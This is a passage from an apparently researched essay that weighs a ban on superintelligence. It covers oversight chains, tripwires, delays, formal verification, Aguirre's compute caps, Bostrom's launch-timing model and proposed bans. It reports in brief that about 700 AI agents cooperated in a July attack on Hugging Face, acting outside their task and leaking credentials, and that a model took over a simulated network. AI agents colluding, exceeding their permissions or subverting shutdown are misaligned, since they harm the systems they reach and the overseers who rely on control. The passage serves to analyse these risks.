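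The story is unfair in that a fern cannot check anything, while people can test today's AI systems quite thoroughly. But it shows that the chain assumes each overseer passes on the original aims intact. Small misunderstandings at every link could add up, leaving the last system with quite different aims even though every overseer is satisfied. The formula also treats the links as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that in practice errors at one link may compound those at another. Overseers built from similar models could share a blind spot. For instance, the AI assistants that helped investigate the July attack tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

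Oversight also has to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight has a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 rounds. That takes nearly six years at one round a month, but would take about seven months if AI development sped up enough to require a round every three days.

### Stops, backups and delays

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* reproduces Bostrom's list of ways to control a superintelligence, which includes "tripwiring", or giving it automatic stops like those on stock exchanges. If the refund agent that was losing its company $100 a minute had a working $500 limit on its account, it would lose at most $500, even if it ran a thousand times faster.

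But such a limit helps little against a danger that nobody foresaw, as Wiener pointed out about failsafe devices. This limit, for example, would never trip if the agent started e-mailing customers' addresses to strangers.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day and its tripwires wrongly flag one in 100,000 as dangerous. The tripwires will halt the work 100 times a day, and the staff will soon want to loosen them.

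Another kind of stop happens by default. Chapter 8 of Aguirre's online essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes chips that run a model only for a licensed amount of time or computation. The model stops when the licence runs out, unless whoever controls the licence renews it. Unlike an ordinary off switch, this protects people who are asleep or cut off from the system. It doesn't help if the controller renews the licence out of habit, the way users of coding agents tend to approve permission requests. The length of each licence also matters, because a very fast system could do a lot of harm within an hour.

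Backups and undo functions postpone the moment when harm becomes permanent, without changing the correction time. If an agent corrupts a database on Monday, a company that keeps old copies can restore it on Thursday. For actions that nobody can undo, a compulsory delay serves the same purpose. If the delay is longer than the correction time, the agent's speed doesn't matter. Suppose the refund company needs an hour to detect and deal with a fault, and its bank holds every refund for two hours. The company loses nothing. If the agent worked ten times faster, ten times as many bad refunds would join the queue, but none would be paid.

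How much a delay slows a job depends on how many irreversible steps the job has. An agent that takes 1,000 one-second steps, the last of them irreversible, would need 2 hours 17 minutes instead of 17 minutes if it had to wait two hours before that last step. If ten irreversible steps had to follow one another, the delays alone would take 20 hours. Many businesses could accept that, but an air-defence unit or a security team trying to shut out an intruder could not.

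Somebody also has to decide which actions are irreversible, which is hard. Even sending a message can be, as in July, when one of the agents' messages contained working credentials for Hugging Face's systems. A series of steps can also be irreversible even if each step could be undone on its own.

A delay is useful only if the overseer can find the error before the delay ends. If a superintelligence designed a drug with a flaw that human chemists would need ten years to find, holding the design back for a week would achieve nothing. People could insist on ordinary clinical trials, but they would then lose most of the speed they built the system for.

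### What a proof can cover

If engineers could prove that a system never makes certain errors, no one would need to correct those errors. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, and then prove mathematically that the program always meets it. A second program checks every step of the proof. Formal verification used to take experts years, so hardly anyone did it.

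In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proofs about software, showed that AI can do most of the work of producing them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input, including those a fuzz test never tries. Fuzz tests can't try them all, because even a single kilobyte of input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

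According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. They show that each program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it fixed some of them to complete the proofs.

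Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Somebody who read one line a second, 40 hours a week, would need about 24 years to read them all. Nobody has to, because the core of a proof checker called Rocq verified every step. Rocq is far less capable than Claude, but a more capable system can't get a false proof past it any more easily unless Rocq has a bug. The best answer to the question of who checks the checker is that, where a system can supply a proof, people need to trust only a simple program and the specification.

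The proofs still leave a good deal to trust. They cover only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a fairly uncommon design. Such restrictions may not last long. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof for a complete program on x86, which is much more widely used and harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first of its kind.

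The specification is a more lasting problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 restate some of the company's code in formal terms and got 16 fixes for real bugs from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but note that it doesn't show the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the program's surroundings. Keles (2026), though enthusiastic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs. For example, a library verified never to crash can still give wrong answers.

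The specification would be far harder to write for a superintelligence. Unlike "does not crash", which has an exact meaning inside a computer, "does not harm people" would require an exact definition of harm and a model of the world with people in it, and nobody has either. The system itself would also be harder to reason about, at least if it resembled today's AI. Programmers wrote the 123 libraries line by line, so their logic can be followed in a proof, but nobody knows how to extract comparable logic from a trained language model.

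Engineers could more easily prove things about the software around an AI system, such as that the bank's queue never releases a payment early. Aguirre's own example is a proof that a human can shut the system down. He thinks AI will make such proofs possible for the more complex programs around a model, and perhaps eventually for the model itself, though he calls this "a very ambitious program". A proved barrier would hold against a system of any speed, as long as the system could act only through the channel the barrier guards. But the proof would not cover hardware flaws or an operator whom the system persuaded to open the barrier.

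### Does mathematics rule out containment?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* makes a stronger claim, that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Its argument starts by assuming that a perfect harm test exists, a program that can examine any other program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so we could use the harm test to find out whether T finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. The perfect harm test therefore cannot exist.

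The proof is sound, but it only rules out a test that works for every possible program. A developer needs a test to work for just one program, and can choose which one. The test could also answer "don't know", provided the developer refused to run anything it did not clear. By the same reasoning, no program can tell for every possible program whether it will crash, yet Claude proved that 239 particular programs will not crash.

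Something similar has since happened with one of the paper's own examples, "busy beavers", which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as they can before stopping. No general method can identify them. In 2016, about 40 programs of one small size seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled every case of that size and checked the proof with Rocq, then called Coq.

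The paper addresses part of this reply by arguing that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. That is a good reason to expect a proof of safety to be extremely hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exists. Nobody has such a proof or knows how to get one, and that is a better argument for a ban than the theorem.

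### Aguirre's caps on computation

The remaining option is to slow the machine down, which Bostrom's list calls "stunting" when it means running the system on inferior hardware. Aguirre would have governments limit computation directly. His 2025 proposal has two caps, both adjustable:

- The computation behind any AI output, including all the training, may not exceed 10^27 operations.
- An AI system may not run at more than 10^20 operations a second.

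The first cap is about 50 times the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. When Aguirre proposed it, no one had used that much computation for one system. The second cap corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by his rough conversion. A cluster running at the second cap would reach the first in 116 days.

To stop companies from evading the caps, Aguirre would count every computation that could have affected an output. If a small model learned from a larger one, the larger model's training would count too. Several networks that work together would count as one system.

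The second cap is far too high to hold a system to human speed. Aguirre estimated in 2023 that 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second are enough for a model like GPT-4 to process text as fast as a person. The cap is 10,000 to 100,000 times higher. It would let one system do as much thinking as at least 10,000 people, or think 10,000 times faster than one person if the hardware allowed. The 2023 version of the essay used a much lower cap, 10^16, as an illustration, which would have held a system close to human speed. The 2025 caps are better understood as a way to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

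A true speed limit would restrict how quickly one step of thought can follow another. Aguirre suggests either chips that won't run a model faster than a set rate or a rule requiring a minimum interval between successive large computations.

He admits that caps on computation become less effective over time. The computation needed to reach a given standard in image recognition has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, matching one that took 10^27 operations to train would take only about 10^25 five years later, and governments would have to cut the cap a hundredfold to keep up. As chips got faster, the rules would also have to cover smaller and cheaper machines. A speed limit on existing systems would be less affected by falling training requirements, but somebody would still have to find all the machines those systems run on.

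### Would a speed limit be enough?

A speed limit would keep a fast system correctable if speed were the only danger. Slowing a system that runs at 50 times human speed by a factor of 50 would not increase the time people need to correct it, and harm that depends on its pace would build up at a fiftieth of the rate. Aguirre's slow executive would again work at the same speed as the company. The system's owners would get their results later, but the system could still do everything it could before. The argument from speed, by itself, therefore supports a speed limit rather than a ban.

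Advocates of a ban reply that the other dangers would remain. A chess beginner with a day for each move will still lose to a grandmaster with one minute, because extra time helps only a player who knows how to use it. Aguirre similarly argues that people who cannot follow a superhuman adviser's reasoning cannot tell whether it could have made an equally convincing case for the opposite course.

Aguirre gives four reasons to expect people to lose control. Nobody knows how to make a powerful AI system loyal. A system that always did good would sometimes have to disobey. People would hand over decisions to a powerful system and be unable to take them back. Rival governments would try to seize or destroy it, by force if necessary. Slowing the system down might make people less eager to hand over decisions, but it would not remove any of these four problems.

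Copies weaken a speed limit too, because fifty copies each running at a fiftieth of the original speed can do as much total work as one unrestricted system. Long chains of reasoning would still take longer, but overseers would have fifty systems to watch. A cap on total computation could prevent this if regulators knew which copies were working together, which OpenAI's managers did not know about their own agents in July.

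The owner of a slowed superintelligence would also be tempted to lift the speed limit. They could make the system 50 times faster by changing a setting or getting a new licence, and would have the most reason to do so in a crisis or when a rival was catching up. Aguirre expects "enormous pressure to use or deploy" any system that was expensive to develop, and thinks people would be tempted to leak or steal it.

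Such pressure can be resisted. European rules have limited heavy lorries to 90 kilometres an hour for decades, even though faster deliveries would be more profitable. The limit has lasted because a device in each lorry enforces it and competitors have to obey it too. Companies would also be strongly tempted to break a ban on superintelligence, but they would first have to build the system, which would probably take months and a large amount of computing power, and inspectors might notice. A company that already had a superintelligence could remove its speed limit in minutes.

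## Does the danger justify a ban rather than regulation?

According to premise 5, nobody should build something that people cannot correct and that could cause a catastrophe. Governments rarely apply such a strict rule to a new technology. They usually let companies go ahead, then tighten the rules after something goes wrong, as American regulators did with trading halts after the flash crash of 2010.

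Regulation that learns from failures works only if people survive them and can still change course. If a superintelligence's first serious error were both irreversible and worldwide, nobody could use the lesson, so the first attempt would have to succeed. This is the main argument for preferring a ban to regulation.

Some regulation comes before any failure, such as the rule that drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug. But a trial works because a harmful drug hurts only the volunteers who take it, and the researchers can then stop the trial. People who want regulation instead of a ban have to show that developers could test a superintelligence while limiting the harm in a similar way.

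### Getting it right the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that developers train a system without understanding what aims they are giving it, and that those aims may match the developers' own only under the conditions of training. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would not have to hate people to kill them, just as people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land.

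Speed is only a secondary part of this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares list fast thinking, easy copying and working without breaks among the reasons people would lose a conflict with a superintelligent system. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a critical review, that they also compare the problem to a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction can escalate before the operators respond. Their other comparisons are with space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, and with computer security, where an attacker needs only one case that the defenders overlooked.

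The most important step in Yudkowsky and Soares's case is their claim that a system too weak to kill everyone, the only kind developers can safely test, "is operating under a different regime" from one that could. Safety methods that worked on every earlier system might therefore fail on the first one whose failure can't be corrected. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp difference. If AI improves gradually, developers can use each generation to make the next one safer, and most of what they learn should carry over. In *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint about the book's fictional scenario, in which a new technique suddenly makes one system far more capable. He thinks this "feels like a deus ex machina".

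Steady progress in AI can still produce sudden changes in what a system is able to do, so danger may not increase gradually. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every finished run. A developer who had tested only Sol could have measured how far it got, but would have had no successful attack to learn from. This doesn't show that safety methods will fail just as suddenly.

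Kraus also argues that AI itself could help solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that seeing a problem is not the same as fixing it, and that a system able to find the solution alone would already be too dangerous to trust. They may be right, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are clever enough to be useful and still safe to use. Their book gives good reasons to fear a catastrophe, but it does not establish the near certainty that its title implies.

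### A case that needs less certainty

A ban can be reasonable even if catastrophe is unlikely. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent, whereas he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's institute would put it at around 95 to 99 per cent. But he still finds it hard to get the chance of the worst outcome in the next decade below 5 to 10 per cent. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 415 million expected deaths.

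Alexander's estimate of the risk, 5 per cent over ten years, is far higher than regulators accept elsewhere. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Alexander's figure is about 50 times higher per year, and the accident would be far worse. If regulators believed his estimate and held a superintelligence to the standard for reactors, they would have to refuse permission to build it, so ordinary regulation, applied strictly, would have the same effect as a ban.

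Alexander nevertheless works on incremental measures, such as making AI companies more open. He also takes seriously the case for waiting for firmer evidence before acting on a speculative danger. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the disaster they feared never came. But in early 2020, when the new coronavirus was still mostly in China, the media dismissed the danger as speculative, and other countries were unprepared when the virus arrived. Waiting is sensible when a danger grows slowly enough for people to respond once they are sure of it. Alexander thinks people have to prevent the danger of superintelligence in advance, because a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre them.

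### What speed adds to the danger

We can separate the contribution of speed from everything else with a simple formula:

chance of catastrophe = chance of a serious fault × chance that nobody corrects it in time.

Speed can make a catastrophe more likely without making a fault more likely. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a fault, whether misalignment, misuse or an ordinary mistake. If people would correct nine faults in ten before the harm became irreversible, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If the system is too fast for them to correct any, it is 20 per cent.

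If the chance of a serious fault were only 0.1 per cent, however, the chance of catastrophe could not exceed 0.1 per cent, no matter how fast the system was. So anyone who wants a ban because of speed also has to argue that serious faults are fairly likely. The attack on Hugging Face in July is some evidence that they are, since hundreds of agents did something they recognised as outside their task. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because developers might train one differently.

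Misuse differs from the other faults because the operators would not want to correct it. If a government ordered a superintelligence to help it seize power, the system would be doing what its operators wanted, and its speed would give everybody else less time to resist. Neither better monitoring by the operators nor a speed limit they could lift themselves would address this, but a ban would if it bound governments as well as companies.

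### Other technologies and the burden of proof

One counterargument AI Impacts lists is that the argument from speed would also support worrying about many other technologies, and it is unclear whether it picks out the dangerous ones. This would be a problem if speed alone were enough, because trading programs are also too fast for people to correct. But premise 5 covers only things that are too fast to correct and could also cause a catastrophe, and few technologies meet both conditions.

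When a technology could cause harm that nobody can undo, scientists sometimes conclude, as advocates of a superintelligence ban do, that it should not be built. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, and nobody could recall them after they had spread. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so the scientists objected before any accident could happen.

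Another counterargument is that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. For it to happen in this way, the system has to develop a serious fault, the harm has to become irreversible before people can correct it, every substitute for human correction has to fail, and the result has to be the end of humanity rather than a smaller disaster. If each of these four steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, it is 0.16 per cent. A sceptic who is undecided about every step is therefore still left with a risk in Alexander's range. To put the risk below that range, the sceptic needs fairly strong doubts about most of the steps, or a very strong doubt about one.

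AI Impacts also questions whether deliberate steering has done much to help civilisation survive. If people have survived mainly because societies are robust, losing the ability to steer would matter less. But individual decisions have sometimes mattered a great deal. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge a computer warning of incoming American missiles, and he correctly reported it as a false alarm. His superiors might have held back anyway, but no one would have had that chance if retaliation had been automatic.

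According to AI Impacts, it is also unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies have. There is less reason for this doubt than there was in 2024, because METR now attributes a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress mostly to AI.

The remaining counterargument is that AI will also speed up defence. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast models could check everything a more capable system writes for signs of malice. By the time a superintelligence appeared, there might also be billions of capable AI agents that could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents might cooperate with one another instead of with people. About 700 agents did cooperate in July's attack, although nearly all ran on the same model. Agents from rival companies might be less likely to cooperate. But fast defenders are little use against immediately irreversible harm,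 such as the release of a virus.

### The cost of waiting

A ban would have victims too if superintelligence could save lives. Nick Bostrom argues this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could develop cures for all diseases and for ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

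His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person has 40 more years to live. With it, everyone's risk of dying falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

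which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold drops to 33 per cent. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable". He meant only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that level.

Most advocates of a ban want to delay superintelligence, not rule it out for ever, so the effect of one more year's delay is more relevant than that of a permanent ban. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of humanity. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and only people now alive count. A year's delay would then let 0.75 per cent of humanity die, while extinction would kill everyone. The delay would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction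 by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.25.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | How much a year's delay must lower extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents every death, and only people now alive count | 0.75 points |
| It prevents one death in ten | 0.075 points |
| It gives everybody ten more years | 0.15 points |
| It prevents every death, but ten future generations as large as today's population also count | 0.07 points |

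In the third row, people who die during the delay lose ten years each. The average person would lose 50 years to extinction, the 40 they could expect anyway plus the extra ten. In the last row, extinction destroys eleven times as many lives, while future generations lose nothing from the delay because they would still get the benefits.

These figures also imply a limit on how long a ban can be worthwhile. If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, then on the first row's assumptions a ban lasting more than about seven years would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed all of that risk. On the last row's assumptions, the limit is about 70 years.

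### Bostrom's best launch date

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk at the start, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

or immediately if the result is negative. Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, so that 20 per cent becomes 18 per cent after one year. The best delay is then about 8 months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50. If it starts at 5 per cent, there should be no delay at all.

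Bostrom overstates the harm of delay by simplifying a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. That is more than three times the real rate of 0.75 per cent, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using the real rate raises the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population would age during the delay, but it would still be years.

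The 8 months become 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. Bostrom adds that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build a superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the real system. This is plausible, but it assumes that the system stays under control while they study it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. If a superintelligence could do irreversible damage during a test, the pause would come too late. Yudkowsky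 and Soares would stop development earlier for this reason.

Bostrom warns that an early pause could also backfire. If it stopped AI development but chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might leap ahead when the pause ended, and people would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady. A badly timed ban could thus worsen the problem that the argument from speed describes. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a ban on algorithm research, which would make such a leap smaller.

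### Who else counts, and who decides

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future people, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers care about them. Häggström also thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Launching a superintelligence also risks everyone's life, unlike risky surgery, which endangers only the patient who chooses it. Häggström would therefore require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket ban, which he suspects goes too far.

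Even a modest concern for future people substantially changes Bostrom's results. One reader recalculated the case with a 20 per cent starting risk, assuming people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. This assumption alone lengthened the delay from 8 months to 11 years. Bostrom replied to other critics that he does not necessarily endorse counting only existing people, but thinks it is worth working out what that view implies.

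Even when future people are counted, waiting is risky because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two risks for humanity as a whole and was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational. Suppose pandemics, wars and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and a superintelligence would remove them. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is much easier to meet than 0.75, but a ban that produced no progress on safety would still not meet it.

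### Until when?

A permanent ban would forbid superintelligence even after somebody had found a way to make it safe. The argument from speed cannot justify that, because its premises may not stay true. Engineers might develop safeguards that reliably correct a fast system, or learn to prove that it would never do certain kinds of harm. Premise 4 would then be false, and speed would no longer be a reason not to build the system. The argument supports a conditional ban instead, which lasts until people can correct a superintelligence or can rely on something else to do it. A permanent ban needs a different justification, such as Yampolskiy's view that people can never understand or predict advanced AI.

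Most prominent advocates want a conditional ban. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. According to Alexander, they expect the ban to last decades and suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can work on the problem.

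A fixed-length pause fits the argument less well. If people still cannot correct a superintelligence when a six-month pause ends, the reason for the pause is as strong as before. The drawbacks of delay are a reason to check regularly whether the condition for lifting the ban has been met, but not to lift it on a set date regardless.

A conditional ban is in effect a licensing system in which nobody can yet qualify for a licence. Bostrom thinks allowing superintelligence only when it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but the standards could be hard to write precisely enough. Without good standards, a regulator would have to either refuse every application, which would be a ban, or approve systems using tests that might miss the danger.

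Licensing in stages is more promising for weaker systems. A regulator could allow each increase in ability only after the developer had shown that people could still correct the current system. This would preserve many of AI's benefits and produce evidence about what works. But the stages would have to stop short of the first system whose failure could be irreversible, and nobody knows where that point is. Given the jump from Sol to Astra, a cautious regulator would leave a wide margin. Regulation below that point is therefore compatible with a ban above it, and someone persuaded by the argument from speed has reason to want both.

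A conditional ban could become permanent by default. Bostrom compares decision-makers to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Leaders who are neither very old nor very ill lose little by waiting, and their successors may feel the same. Clear conditions for lifting the ban would make this less likely, but they are as hard to write as the conditions for a licence. If they are vague, governments could lift the ban too early under commercial pressure, or never lift it.

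### Should people ever hand over decisions?

Even if a superintelligence met every safety condition, people would still have to choose how much to let it decide. AI companies publicly debated this in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The Straits Times reported, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

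Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He insisted that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

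Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he distinguishes this from letting it complete tasks. In Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which appears to reprint an Axios report, he says that greater autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and would save many lives. He also says it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

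The distinction is clear for a single car or drug, but less clear for thousands of tasks that together determine how a society runs. In Aguirre's story of the slow chief executive, nobody ever decides to hand over the company. A government that let a fast AI system draft its budgets, allocate its police and negotiate its contracts could lose control just as gradually, even if a minister still had to sign every law.

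Someone willing to hand over such decisions rejects premise 5, at least for a system that has earned enough trust. This position is coherent because a system that governed better than people might rarely need correcting. But people would have to be right about the system before they gave up the power to change their minds. A government could keep that power by handing over one kind of decision at a time, for a fixed period, while its own officials stayed able to do the work. This approach would lose some of the system's speed, and would work only if the system could not do anything irreversible before the period ended.

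## What would a ban forbid, and could it be enforced?

A criminal law has to describe what it forbids precisely enough for a developer to know whether a project is legal. The four best-known proposals for banning superintelligence are a public statement, a bill in the US Congress, a bill in the British Parliament and a draft treaty. Each describes what it would ban differently, and none defines superintelligence by how fast it thinks.

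### One sentence with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement, a single sentence quoted in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build the technology "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

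The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, there are over 800 prominent signatories. By the end of 2025, tens of thousands of people had signed.

The statement refers to correction only in the word "controllably". A system too fast for anyone to correct would presumably fail the first condition, so the argument from speed supports only that condition. The second would keep even a system proven safe illegal if the public did not want it. The statement sets no penalty and leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand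 for adequate safety measures.

The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the "current status quo of unregulated development". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first under sensible rules, and others may have had no opinion.

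The 64 per cent figure is better evidence, because the view those people held is close to the statement's first condition. But the figure comes from an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition, and people with that view could still oppose a ban that delayed new medicines or that China ignored. It also doesn't show support for a permanent ban.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with no condition for lifting the ban. The argument from speed can't justify going that far.

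The definition seems to have changed between those two dates. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at about human level. In a post that Axios quotes, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human", which is a much higher standard than matching human performance.

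According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This leaves open which humans the systems must beat. Astra already scores well above the human reference on short office tasks, but an expert in a given field may still do better. A second definition covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

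The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who analysed the text in November for the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six listed traits and notes that any one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even inside a company. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives subverting shutdown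 commands as another example.

The bill therefore does involve speed, but only the speed of AI progress, one of the four kinds AI Impacts distinguished. The shutdown trait concerns correction directly, though only the last stage of correction. In arguing for the bill, the sponsors complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. That complaint is about slow detection, which better monitoring might have fixed.

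Work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, would stop at once. Stan reports that it could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. The pause has no fixed end, so Congress could prolong it by being slow to fund the department. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

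Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The sponsors said in a September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both are among the bill's listed traits. The first claim is hard to dispute after the attack on Hugging Face. The second is debatable, because AI has sped up research at Anthropic but did badly when Epoch AI had it work alone. A supporter could answer that a ban should start well short of the dangerous point, and that AI may already be closer to that point than is safe. That position is coherent, but it is a case for banning existing AI systems, which many people who would vote to ban superintelligence would not accept.

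Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. This matters because developers often can't tell before training whether a model will have one of the traits.

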